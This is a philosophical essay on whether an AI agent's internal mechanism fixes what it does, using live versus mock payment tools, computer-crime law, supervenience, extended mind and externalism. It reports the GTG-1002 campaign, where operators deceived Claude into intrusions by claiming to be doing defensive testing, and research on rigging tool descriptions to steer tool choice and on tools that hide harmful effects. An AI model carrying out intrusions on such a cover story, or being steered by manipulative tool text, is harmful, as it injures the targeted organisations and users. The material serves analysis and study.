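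Actions in a test environment can have real effects. Stripe's *Testing use cases* warns that changing some settings in the company's older test environment may also change them for the live business. A user can also have Stripe email an invoice to a customer from a test environment, which would send a real email for a simulated payment.

### Permission and computer crime

Security testers hired by businesses to break into their systems use many of the same scanners and password-guessing programs as criminals. A log of the commands may look the same in both cases, and the difference is often whether the owner agreed to the break-in.

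The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Among other things, it makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and thereby obtain information from a protected computer, which includes any computer that affects interstate or foreign communication. A person can also break this rule by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they aren't entitled to obtain or alter. The statute doesn't define "authorization" itself.

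Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, the access they intend is unauthorised, and they know this at the time. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from anyone who does. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, *Computer Misuse Act*, the offence is complete once the defendant has made any computer, even their own, perform a function with the necessary intent. Someone can therefore commit it without gaining access to the target or affecting it in any way.

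The table compares the two rules for a tester who intentionally gets into a system and copies data. It leaves out attempts, which are separate offences.

| Did the owner consent? | Does the tester think so? | Access without authorisation under the US statute? | Offence under section 1 of the UK Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

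The two rules give different results in the third row. Authorisation depends mainly on facts outside the tester, such as a contract or an email from the owner, but the Section 1 offence also depends on the tester's state of mind. The Crown Prosecution Service says recklessness isn't enough, so a tester who carelessly trusted a forged letter of permission would not commit this offence.

American law also takes the tester's state of mind into account, though less explicitly. The statute requires intentional access, and the Department of Justice has a policy of not charging people with access "without authorization" unless they knew the facts that made it unauthorised. The policy restricts prosecutors but doesn't change the wording of the offence. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors should also decline to prosecute if the conduct was good-faith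 security research and the defendant intended it to be. Under the department's definition, as given by Legal News, the sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, in a way designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results mainly to improve security.

Permission can change while the agent and its tools stay the same. Suppose a company hires a firm to test its server, and the firm uses an AI agent. At noon the company emails the firm to withdraw its consent, but nobody reads the email until one o'clock. The agent copies a file at 11:30 and again at 12:30. The model, the tool description, the program that runs the command and the credentials are the same both times, but only the first copy is authorised. Whether the agent performed an authorised test therefore depends on what the company had agreed to at the time, as well as on the mechanism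 and the tools.

### A model told that it was testing defences

A real espionage campaign raised the question of what act an agent performs when people lie to it about permission. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and reports that the operation relied mostly on openly available security-testing tools. According to the report, the human operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced it that it was doing defensive testing.

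The false story was part of the model's input. It could make the model more likely to run a scan or try a password, but the targets had never given the operators permission. The successful intrusions were therefore unauthorised access, whatever the model had read, and it would be false to describe them as a defensive test for a client, because there was no such client.

A human contractor who sincerely believed the same story would belong in the third row of the table. In Britain, the contractor wouldn't commit the section 1 offence, but the operators could, because they knew the truth and caused computers to perform the functions. The contractor would still have broken into the systems, though the false belief would be relevant to the contractor's guilt and to whether the break-in was *knowing*.

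It's less clear whether we can describe Claude as a deceived contractor. This account of the operators' conversations with Claude comes from Anthropic, and "convinced" is Anthropic's interpretation of them. The cover story might have led the model to treat the targets as willing clients, or it might have made a refusal less likely without producing anything like a belief about consent. Claude could have issued the same commands in either case. Models in several evaluation incidents in 2026 also had false information about their targets, though it came from the people testing them.

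In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), a British case discussed in the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, two police officers asked an operator to look up information on the police national computer, concealing that they wanted it for personal reasons. The House of Lords later suggested that this may not have been unauthorised access, because the operator had authority to answer requests that officers made in the proper form. The GTG-1002 operators could not have used this argument, because their targets had not given Claude permission to access their systems.

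### Whose act it is in law

Legal systems usually assign the consequences of automated acts to people or companies without first deciding whether the software is an agent. In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It covers computer systems that can act without a person reviewing each action. If the parties to a contract have agreed how to attribute these actions, that agreement applies. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that attribution.

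Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent orders 5,000 chairs when the office needs 50. Under the Model Law, the order is the company's. But a separate provision may prevent the seller from relying on the order if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that. The tool call can therefore count as the company's order without obliging the company to buy the chairs.

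For the British criminal offence of impairing a computer, "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done. The operator of an AI agent can therefore do the act in the legal sense without typing any of the commands.

When an offence or a contract dispute depends on knowledge, courts have to decide whose knowledge matters. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a company's trading software to sell at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether the company knew that the other side was making a mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known, because the software followed fixed rules that he had written. That approach would be hard to apply to a language model, since nobody writes a rule for each of its outputs and its users may not know about a particular tool call until after it happens.

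These rules determine who has to pay or face a charge. They don't show that the user performed the act in any deeper sense, or that the software didn't. A legislature could assign every purchase by a vending machine to the machine's owner, and we would learn nothing from that about how the machine works.

### Is the physical act the real one?

A sceptic might reply that when the agent paid the supplier, the only real event was some circuits changing state, and people then called the result a "payment". This is partly right, since some of the most important facts about what an agent did have little to do with permission. Withdrawing consent at noon doesn't alter the file that the agent copies at 12:30. And if an authorised test crashes a hospital's booking system, the patients lose their appointments just as they would in a criminal attack.

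But it's hard to say which physical event is the payment. It can't be the computation behind the call, because that may be the same when the key is a test key and no money moves. It can't be a change to the supplier's balance either, because a bank can credit the wrong account and the payer will still have paid. The philosopher Barry Smith raised a related problem for Searle's formula. A banknote is a physical object that counts as money, but the money in a bank account isn't a physical object, and the bank's computer only holds records of it. Searle later accepted that some institutional facts have no underlying physical object.

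Payments can have effects beyond those of people's beliefs about them, though the sceptic could also argue that they don't. A supplier who wrongly believes that the money has arrived stops sending reminders, just as if it had, but only until somebody checks. If the supplier and the company disagree, they can find out whether and when the supplier's bank accepted the order, and both may be wrong. The answer can determine who bears a loss if one of the banks fails that week. People made the rules for using the label "payment", but it isn't arbitrary, because they can misapply it, investigate and correct the mistake.

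Davidson's view partly supports the sceptic, because the legal description needn't add a second event to the physical one. But this doesn't make the physical description the only true one. If the sceptic insists that it is, the objection applies to tool calls and characters as well as to payments and attacks. A string of characters is a tool call only because a harness treats that format as one, and electrical states in a computer are characters only under a shared code. Two servers can produce the same call from different electrical states. Someone who accepted only physical descriptions couldn't even say that the agent had made the same call with the test key and the live key.

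## The argument from identical outputs connected to different tools

Suppose two copies of the payment agent process the same invoice. Both perform the same computation and emit the same call, but the first copy's call goes to a live bank interface and the second's goes to a mock. Only the first copy pays the supplier. This suggests that a model's mechanism can't determine on its own whether the agent makes a payment.

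The argument below is a reconstruction that combines work on AI agents with the philosophy of action. It isn't any single author's.

1. Two runs of an agent can share the same weights, input, activations and output.
2. The programs that execute this output can still differ.
3. Because the programs differ, one run can pay the supplier while the other doesn't.
4. Therefore, the mechanism alone doesn't fix whether the agent made a payment.

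Philosophers would call this a failure of *supervenience*. Facts of type A supervene on facts of type B if no two cases can differ in A without differing in B. For example, a class's average height supervenes on the heights of its pupils, because two classes whose pupils match in height can't have different averages. Davidson used the term in "Mental Events" (1970) for the way he thought mental characteristics depend on physical ones.

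Let m stand for the weights, input, activations and output of a run, and let P be 1 if the run results in a payment and 0 if it doesn't. If the mechanism determined whether a payment is made, there would be a function g such that P = g(m) for every run. But P is 1 with the live interface and 0 with the mock, even though m is the same, so this one pair of runs is enough to rule out g. Including the output in m favors the view that the mechanism determines the payment, because the decoder also helps to determine the output.

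The same point holds for probabilities. If the network gives the call a probability of 0.7 and the live interface carries out 98% of the calls it receives, the probability of a payment is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69, with the live interface and zero with the mock.

The tools alone don't determine whether a payment occurs either, since no payment occurs if the network outputs a question to the user instead of a call to send_payment.

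*Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) treats the agent and its environment as separate functions and defines the outcome of an action as a *map*, which gives a result for every possible starting state. In the paper's example, a robot arranges dominoes before one of them is pushed, and which dominoes fall depends on how all the others are standing. If we count the program that receives the payment call as part of the starting state, both runs have the same map but different starting states. A full description of what the call does would then give its result under each condition: it pays the supplier if the interface is live and the account has enough money, it prints a line if the printing program receives it, and so on.

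### The closed-system assumption

Aghzal and colleagues come closest to stating this argument in print. They identify three assumptions behind successful interpretability research. Localizability means that a few components or input positions produce the behaviour, and stationarity means researchers can compare runs against a stable baseline. The *closed-system assumption* is that researchers can explain an outcome without looking outside the model.

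Aghzal and colleagues argue that this last assumption fails for agents, because identical computations can have different outcomes when the environment changes. A method that examines only the model then can't observe some of the factors that make outcomes vary. On their project page, they describe failure as "jointly determined" by the model's computation and the environment.

This is very close to the argument about payments, but Aghzal and colleagues are trying to explain why agents fail, and they don't discuss which acts agents perform. They mostly have in mind changes in the environment's state (E in their notation), whereas the payment example changes the program that responds to the call (f). The payment argument would work equally well if only E differed, with one live interface and two different bank balances.

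Aghzal and colleagues support the claim with examples but don't test it directly. None of the six observations in their web-agent experiment keeps the computation fixed while the website changes. The lack of a direct test matters little, because the claim follows from the order of events in an agent's loop.

### Whether two runs can match exactly

Two runs of a model can share every activation. Hosted models often give different answers to the same request, but this variation is avoidable. Thinking Machines Lab's article on its causes includes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and checks that the result is the same to the last bit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports fully repeatable computation for whole models in SGLang, a program for running them, even when the decoder samples its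 tokens. This added about 34% performance overhead.

In a tool-use experiment reported in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took such precautions when they ran 200 questions twice, one request at a time, and got identical answers. When they repeated four larger tests without them, sending requests in batches, up to 7% of the answers changed in three tests and 49% changed in the fourth.

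An engineer could also avoid the problem by saving the agent's state just after the network finishes generating the call. One copy of the saved agent could then send the call to the live interface, and another could send it to the mock. Both copies would come from the same computation, so hardware variation could not make their activations differ up to that point.

### One description for two programs

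The two networks can receive the same input only if both tools have the same description. This is possible because a description doesn't determine what a tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a tool as a pair (D, C), where D is what the model can read (the tool's name, input format and description) and C is the code. They call a tool inconsistent if the code performs different functions from those in D, or has effects that D doesn't mention. In one of their examples, a weather tool also saves the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. In another, a tool described as searching for local files by name deletes them.

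Shi and colleagues checked 19,200 pairs of descriptions and code from 2,214 real servers and found that 9.93% were inconsistent. They prompted a language model to say whether each description and its code agreed, prompted it separately to say whether they conflicted, and used a further prompt to settle any disagreement, so the figure depends on the model's judgement. It also includes descriptions that are merely vague and many that promise more than the code delivers. The share of tools that do something dangerous that their descriptions conceal may therefore be far lower.

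Some inconsistencies between a tool's description and its code arise when a developer updates the code but forgets to update the description. An agent can then receive the same input and make the same call before and after the update but run different code, which gives the kind of pair the argument requires.

Usually, though, different tools have different descriptions. A company may describe its live tool as "sends a payment" and its test tool as "simulates a payment for staff training". If an agent emits send_payment(supplier, 500) in both cases, the outputs match but the activations almost certainly don't. This pair can't show that the payment fails to supervene on the mechanism, because the two mechanisms are in different states. Someone could even argue that the mechanism does fix the act, because one network was computing how to make a payment and the other how to simulate one. To rule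 this out, the activations must match as well as the outputs, and they are unlikely to match when a company compares its test system with its live one.

### Experiments that rename or redescribe tools

Several recent experiments show how much a tool's name and description can affect a model's choices. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests that each needed one tool and added a second tool to each, identical to the first except for its description and a number at the end of its name. They tested both orders because models tend to favour the tool listed first.

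One edit added a sentence that described the tool as the most effective for the purpose and recommended calling it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Describing a tool as "actively maintained" also increased its use. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 79.7% of cases and the original in 18.6%.

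Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave models multiple-choice questions about molecules, along with tools that could answer them, and changed the tools' descriptions and execution separately. When they asked how many heavy atoms one molecule contained, Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of five wordings of the question and got the right answer each time. Under the fifth wording, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. The table shows how often three models called at least one tool, averaged over the five wordings.

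| Change to the tools | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 50% | 89% |
| Half of the tools' answers replaced with wrong ones | 84% | 49% | 89% |
| Second tool description | 97% | 94% | 100% |
| Third tool description | 88% | 64% | 98% |

Wrong answers from the tools hardly changed these figures, as expected, because a model makes its first call before it receives any answer. But one new tool description nearly doubled the share of questions on which Phi-4 called a tool, even though the tools' programs stayed the same. These are fairly small open models, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the strongest current agents. The difference between changing answers and changing descriptions should carry over, because it depends only on when the network reads each piece of text.

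The evidence about names is more mixed. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools and tested it on tools with familiar names but new descriptions that forbade their use. Before training, the model's accuracy was 29.8 points lower on this test than with the normal tools. After 800 steps of training on worked examples, the gap was 50.4 points. A version trained by trial and error with rewards lost less accuracy, and mixing altered examples into the training on worked examples cut the gap to 4.1 points.

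In contrast, *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) found that tool names barely mattered. An agent that repairs faulty Android app builds succeeded on 74.0% of first attempts with meaningful tool names and 73.5% with generic labels such as "tool_A". Masking keywords in the tool descriptions reduced the success rate to 63.4%. The results probably differ partly because a generic label only removes a clue, whereas Lv and colleagues made the name and description conflict. But the model they trained on worked examples also did much worse when random labels replaced the names, so its narrow training probably contributed too.

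Names may matter more to small models. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) compared the effects of renaming tools to suit a model and of rewriting their descriptions. On tasks that required several tools, Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.3% with the new names and 72.2% with the new descriptions. Names can also limit how well researchers can switch a model from one tool to another by changing its activations directly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried this on eight models and couldn't switch any of them between tools whose names all began with "get". The method worked as well for these tools as for the others once each name began with a different token.

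Changing a tool's description doesn't always change a model's output. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) proposes adding a copy of a tool that has one difference, such as a description revealing that its data is out of date. If an agent picks this copy when it needs current data, its choice didn't depend on that part of the description.

All these changes act through the model's input, so they don't support the argument about payments. But they make comparisons between test and live systems harder to interpret. If an agent pays an invoice in the live system but not in the test system, the reason could be the different bank interface or the word "test" in a description.

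### A payment over three steps

Two runs that start with identical inputs rarely stay identical for long. Suppose the agent looks up an invoice, pays it and then follows up, using live tools in one run and test tools with the same descriptions in the other. The table shows one way the runs could go.

| Step | Same input in both runs? | Live run | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Calls get_invoice and receives "500 due" | Calls get_invoice and receives "500 due" |
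| 2 | Yes | Calls send_payment; the money moves and the tool returns "pending" | Calls send_payment; no money moves and the tool returns "success" |
| 3 | No | Calls check_payment to see whether the money has arrived | Calls send_email to tell the supplier that the company has paid |

The tools at step 1 are different programs, but they return the same text, so the two networks also receive the same input at step 2. They then perform the same computation and make the same payment call. Only the live tool moves money, and it does so before either network reads a reply.

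At step 3, one network reads "pending" and the other reads "success", so their activations and calls now differ. If the email tool is real, the test run sends the supplier a false message that the live run doesn't send. We can't use this difference to show that the mechanism doesn't determine the act, because the two networks were no longer in the same state.

The strict argument therefore applies up to and including the call that returns the first different reply. It would have covered only step 1 if the two invoice tools had returned different timestamps, and it could have extended to step 3 if the mock had returned "pending" instead of "success". A perfect imitation could in principle keep the runs identical indefinitely, but real replies contain transaction numbers and times, and Stripe's also include whether the payout was live.

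Lv and colleagues describe how such differences spread. Their agent chooses each action based on its whole history, so a change in one observation changes the input to every later choice. In the web-agent experiment by Aghzal and colleagues, changing one step made the pages in the two runs sharply different.

One of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests shows roughly how large the effect is. They kept the tool descriptions the same but made every tool reply "no information". Qwen3-30B-A3B answered almost all the molecule questions correctly with working tools, but only 49% with the empty ones. On questions about financial tables, four of the six models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the limit of six calls in 17% to 68% of attempts, depending on the model.

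A different reply from a tool doesn't always change an agent's behaviour, though. When a tool told Lv and colleagues' agent to use another tool instead, the version trained on worked examples often carried on as if its call had succeeded. Two runs can therefore produce identical outputs even after their inputs have diverged, but in that case the runs match only in their outputs.

### If memory and the harness are part of the system

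The argument assumes that the mechanism ends at the edge of the network. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that human thinking can extend outside the head. They compare Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and finds the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and they conclude that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. Their principle is that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in someone's head should also count when part of it happens elsewhere.

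An agent's notes file is a bit like Otto's notebook, particularly if the harness adds it to the model's input at every step. If the file is part of the agent's mind, researchers who study only the network are missing part of the system. For example, a probe trained to detect plans in a model that works alone might miss a plan once the agent stores it in a file and reads it back one line at a time.

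Including the notes file in the mechanism doesn't affect the argument about payments, since two agents can have identical files. Including the harness does affect it, because one harness sends the call to the live interface and the other sends it to the mock, so the two extended mechanisms aren't identical.

But the argument is easy to repair. Suppose the network, notes file, harness and live interface are all the same in both runs, but the company's account contains 5,000 dollars in the first run and 300 in the second. The bank carries out the first payment and declines the second. Someone could respond by counting the bank account as part of the mechanism too. If they respond this way to every such case, the "mechanism" will eventually include everything the payment depends on, and it will be trivially true that the mechanism determines whether the payment happens.

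Clark and Chalmers' reasoning also doesn't apply easily to a bank interface. They count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents. A bank interface carries out an agent's instructions and doesn't store its beliefs in this way.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the extended mind even in Otto's case. They accuse its defenders of confusing what a process interacts with and what it consists of, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the room's temperature and may control the heating, but the expansion happens in the strip, not the whole room. By the same reasoning, a notes file can affect every call an agent makes without being part of the mechanism that produces those calls.

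Clark answers that the notebook counts because of the role it plays, not merely because Otto interacts with it. That seems a fair description of what he and Chalmers argued, but it leaves open how similar the roles have to be. Otto, for instance, has to read his notebook, while Inga doesn't have to read anything. We don't need to settle this to assess the argument about payments, because we can make that argument with either boundary.

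### Different acts or only different consequences

A more serious objection is that the two agents may have performed the same act, and the live interface only gave one agent's act an extra effect. Similarly, if two people post identical cheques and the postal service loses one, we might say that both people did the same thing but only one succeeded.

Whether this objection works depends on how we count acts. Someone who claims that the mechanism doesn't determine *which acts exist* needs a view like Goldman's. On Davidson's view, the argument shows only that the mechanism doesn't determine which descriptions of the agent's act are true. Conclusion 4 holds on both views, because it is only about whether the agent made a payment.

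The objector could reject that conclusion only by saying that an agent's acts never include anything beyond its output. If the same rule applied to people, Anscombe's man at the pump would never have poisoned anyone, because he only moved his arm, and a person who pressed "send" on a bank transfer would not have paid a bill. One can use the word "act" this way, but it makes the original question trivial, since the mechanism and the decoder produce the output by definition.

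*Explanation and Understanding* (G. H. von Wright, 1971) distinguishes the *result* of an action, which is the change that has to occur for the action to have taken place, from its *consequences*, which are whatever that change brings about. When someone opens a window, the result is that the window is open, and a cooler room is a consequence. The supplier's being paid is a consequence if the act is emitting a call, but it is the result if the act is paying the supplier, and without it the agent hasn't performed that act. So the objector can't dismiss the payment as a mere consequence without first choosing a description of the act that leaves it out.

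The objection is more convincing when the aim is to assess the model. Suppose the invoice is fraudulent and the agent tries to pay it through a mock interface. No money leaves the company, but the developer has learned that the same network would output the same call through a live interface if given the same input. Testing agents with mocks would be of little use otherwise. The mock run is as strong a reason as a live payment would be not to trust this agent with the company's bank account.

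## Intention, belief and trying as what the mechanism might fix

The best argument that the mechanism determines what a model does starts from tests like the one with the fraudulent invoice. Tools help determine whether a payment happens, but the mechanism may still determine what the model was *trying* to do, which is often what people want to know when they ask about an act.

### What success and failure have in common

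Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby argued that every intentional action involves trying, even when it takes no effort. On this view, a woman who simply ties her shoes also tries to tie them, though it sounds odd to say so. *Are you trying?* explains that O'Shaughnessy thinks this because we can imagine situations that would reveal the trying. Suppose an onlooker suspects that someone has glued the laces down. The onlooker can correctly say "She's trying to tie her shoes", and the remark is still true if the laces turn out to be fine. O'Shaughnessy adds that any action could go wrong, so an onlooker could always have had a similar doubt. Hornsby agrees that trying is integral to doing something intentionally, though she allows that the argument may not be conclusive.

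In *Actions* (1980), Hornsby identified actions with tryings. When a man raises his arm, his trying to raise it is an event inside his body that causes the arm to rise, and this event is his action. Davidson thought that the queen's killing of the king was the movement of her hand, whereas on Hornsby's view it was her trying to move her hand, which caused that movement.

O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby were writing about people, so applying their work to tool calls is a reconstruction. When an agent's call reaches a mock bank interface, it is natural to say that the agent tried to pay the supplier and failed. An agent whose call reaches the live interface can be in exactly the same internal state until the call arrives, so it seems that it tried too. If trying is an internal event, the mechanism and the decoder produce all of it, and the bank only determines whether the attempt succeeds.

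Disjunctivists deny that success and failure share a core of this kind. The name comes from the philosophy of perception, where disjunctivists think that "I seem to see a loaf of bread" can be true because I see a loaf or because I'm hallucinating one, and that these are different kinds of state. A disjunctivist about action thinks that someone who acts with the intention of paying a bill is either paying it intentionally or doing something that falls short of paying it. On this view, we understand the failure only as a failed payment, much as we understand a forged banknote only in relation to genuine ones.

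An engineer can guarantee that a model's success and failure began with the same internal state by starting both runs from one saved state, whereas this is very hard to check in people. Disjunctivists can accept that the activations match and still deny that both runs involve the same trying. But their view is harder to defend for models, because the same invoice, instructions and computation explain why the agent made the call in both runs, and the successful payment adds nothing to that explanation.

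Some of the debate concerns people who try without doing anything. Landry's patient, a nineteenth-century case, had no feeling in his arm. When he tried to raise it with his eyes shut, he didn't notice that someone was holding it down. According to a review of David-Hillel Ruben's *The Metaphysics of Action*, O'Shaughnessy insisted that something in the world at that time must have made it true that the man tried. *Trying and the Arguments from Total Failure* questions whether we understand such "naked" tryings well enough to rely on them. A call to a mock tool isn't a total failure, because the agent produces the call. The closest equivalent to total failure would be a decoder that blocks a payment call to which the network gave a probability of 0.9. If the agent asks the user a question instead, it seems too generous to say that it tried to pay.

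Philosophers also disagree about whether trying is an event. Ruben (2013), in *Trying in some way*, challenges the assumption that "her trying to tie her shoes" refers to any particular thing, whether a mental event, a brain state or a physical action. Payton (2021), who disagrees with Ruben, summarises Ruben's alternative: someone tries to do something if they would have done it intentionally had all the conditions necessary for success been present. On this view, an agent connected to a mock payment interface tried to pay if it would have paid intentionally through a live one with enough money in the account. *Let me go and try* (2021) offers a simpler view, that trying to pay is just doing something with the intention of paying. *Acting, Willing and Trying* identifies physical tryings with people's movements, and the equivalent for an AI agent would presumably be emitting the tool call.

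On all of these accounts, a call to a mock payment tool can be an attempt to pay. They differ over where the attempt is, or whether it is a thing at all, but an attempt to pay must involve an intention to pay. The case for the mechanism therefore depends on whether the mechanism can determine what an agent intends.

### Attempts that cannot succeed

Criminal law often deals with people who fail to commit a crime because they are wrong about the facts. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, which applies in England and Wales, a person who intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it can be guilty of an attempt even if the offence was impossible. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the attempt conviction of a man who was carrying harmless vegetable matter that he believed to be illegal drugs. A year earlier, the House had taken the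 opposite view and cleared a woman who believed the video recorder she had bought was stolen. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, a person's liability for an attempt also depends on the circumstances as that person believed them to be.

Suppose a thief tries to transfer money out of a stranger's account on a training copy of a bank's website, believing it is the live site. No money moves, but the thief may be guilty of attempted theft. Someone who mistakes the live site for the training copy could transfer real money out of the account without attempting to steal anything.

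An agent can be wrong in the same two ways. The table assumes that the agent has intentions and accepts its tool description as true.

| Tool description | What runs | Does the supplier get paid? | Is the agent trying to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sends a payment" | Live interface | Yes | Yes |
| "Sends a payment" | Mock | No | Yes |
| "Simulates a payment" | Live interface | Yes | No |
| "Simulates a payment" | Mock | No | No |

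Whether the supplier gets paid depends on the code that runs when the agent calls its tool. But the agent decides what to call based on what it reads, including the tool's description, and this also determines whether it is trying to pay. The description can affect the call only through the network, so the mechanism, given its input, appears to determine what the agent is trying to do.

The law supports this distinction between an aim and its outcome, but it doesn't show that trying is an inner event. A criminal attempt requires an outward act as well as an intention, and courts infer the intention largely from what people said and did. A traveller who brings in goods that he wrongly thinks are illegal to import hasn't attempted an offence, because the offence he has in mind doesn't exist. Whether someone has attempted a crime therefore depends partly on the law, which is outside the person's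 mind.

### Twin Earth and arthritis

The case for the mechanism also assumes that the *content* of an intention, what it is an intention to do, is internal. Many philosophers deny this. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been internally alike in every relevant way. Putnam argued that "water" still referred to H₂O when the man on Earth used it and to XYZ when his double did.

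Philosophers soon extended the argument from words to thoughts. If the man on Earth decides to fetch some water, he intends to fetch H₂O, though he wouldn't put it that way. His double intends to fetch XYZ. Nothing inside the two men accounts for this difference in their intentions.

Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) describes a man who knows a good deal about his arthritis but tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. The man has a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same internal history, in a community that differs only in using the word "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There he says the same words but doesn't have a false belief about arthritis, because his word doesn't mean arthritis.

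Burge's argument applies to payments. Under Article 4A, a company's bank transfer to its supplier normally counts as payment only when the supplier's bank accepts the order. Another community might use "payment" to mean merely sending an order. If its texts contained nothing that revealed the difference, a model trained on them could be identical to one trained on ours. By Burge's reasoning, the first model would intend to send an order and the second would intend to pay.

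Externalism is the view that thoughts have wide content, which is content that depends on a system's surroundings or history. Narrow content depends only on internal states. The two men in Putnam's example might share a narrow content such as "the clear liquid around here", which picks out different liquids because they live in different places. But narrow content is hard to put into words, because the words "clear" and "liquid" may themselves have wide content.

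### Reading a model's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers what externalism means for researchers who want to read a model's beliefs and goals from its internal states. Beliefs, desires and intentions are *propositional attitudes*, or attitudes towards a proposition such as "the supplier receives 500 dollars". Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a model isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a model could have that proposition as a goal, believe it, or suppose it while working out what would follow.

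Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. His example is a chess program whose log shows the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a particular move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A similar log for the payment agent would separate its goal of settling the invoice from its confidence that the call will settle it.

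Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Researchers have edited a model's weights so that its output places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even recommends flying there to see it. But when a prompt mentions a tower in Rome and leaves its name blank, the edited model doesn't fill in "the Eiffel Tower". Probes can recover the positions of pieces from a network trained on the board game Othello, and when researchers change the activations that represent a piece, the network makes moves that fit the altered board. Chalmers thinks this kind of intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe alone, though he notes that probes and weight editing have mostly been used to study states like belief and don't clearly extend to goals.

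He divides theories of mental content into two broad groups. *Information* theories assign content by what a state correlates with, as when a neuron represents edges because it fires when edges are present, while *use* theories assign it by what the state leads the system to do. Information theories work better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use theories often leave several contents equally possible. Many theories now combine the two. A payment is fairly abstract, so a theory that relied only on correlations would probably handle it poorly.

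If externalism is correct, even complete knowledge of a model's computation may not reveal its attitudes. Chalmers suggests three ways for interpretability researchers to respond:

- **Include the environment.** The interpreter receives facts about the model's surroundings along with its weights and activations. For the payment agent, these might include which bank its tool reaches. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and that some of the relevant facts may be unknown.
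- **Look only for narrow content.** Chalmers has argued elsewhere that all mental states have narrow content as well as wide content, and he thinks that narrow content may be enough for many purposes. The agent's goal might then be "make the transfer that this function is described as making".
- **Mix the two.** The interpreter uses facts about the environment where they are available and fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere. Chalmers thinks that writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" usually costs little explanatory power.

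Narrow content seems enough for predicting the next call, because anything that affects the call must act through the input and the network's internal state. It is less helpful for finding out whom the agent meant to pay. If two companies trade under the same name, the narrow content may be only "the supplier named on this invoice", and an investigator would have to find out where the invoice came from. The mixed approach is probably the most useful in practice, but it means accepting that the mechanism doesn't determine everything an agent intends.

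### One copy with a bank and one with a mock

Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model, one always connected to a live bank interface and the other to a mock. Each has processed 10,000 invoices, and the mock imitates the bank's replies so well that both copies have received exactly the same text. They now make the same payment call from the same internal state. Only the first copy pays a supplier, but it is less clear whether the two intend the same thing.

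The two copies may not be attempting the same thing if the content of their internal states depends on their present surroundings. Chalmers describes informational theories, which he associates with the philosopher Fred Dretske, as relying more on correlations in the current environment. The activations behind the first copy's calls correlate with money reaching suppliers, while the same activations in the second copy correlate only with a mock program returning the word "success". The second copy would then be like Putnam's man on Twin Earth, and its calls would be successful attempts to get the mock program to reply.

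This result is strange, partly because the two copies aren't quite like Putnam's pair. The man on Twin Earth has never had contact with H₂O, whereas both copies learned the word "payment" in training from texts by people who make real payments. The copy with the mock is more like someone who grows up on Earth and moves to Twin Earth without noticing. When he first asks for water there, he surely still means H₂O.

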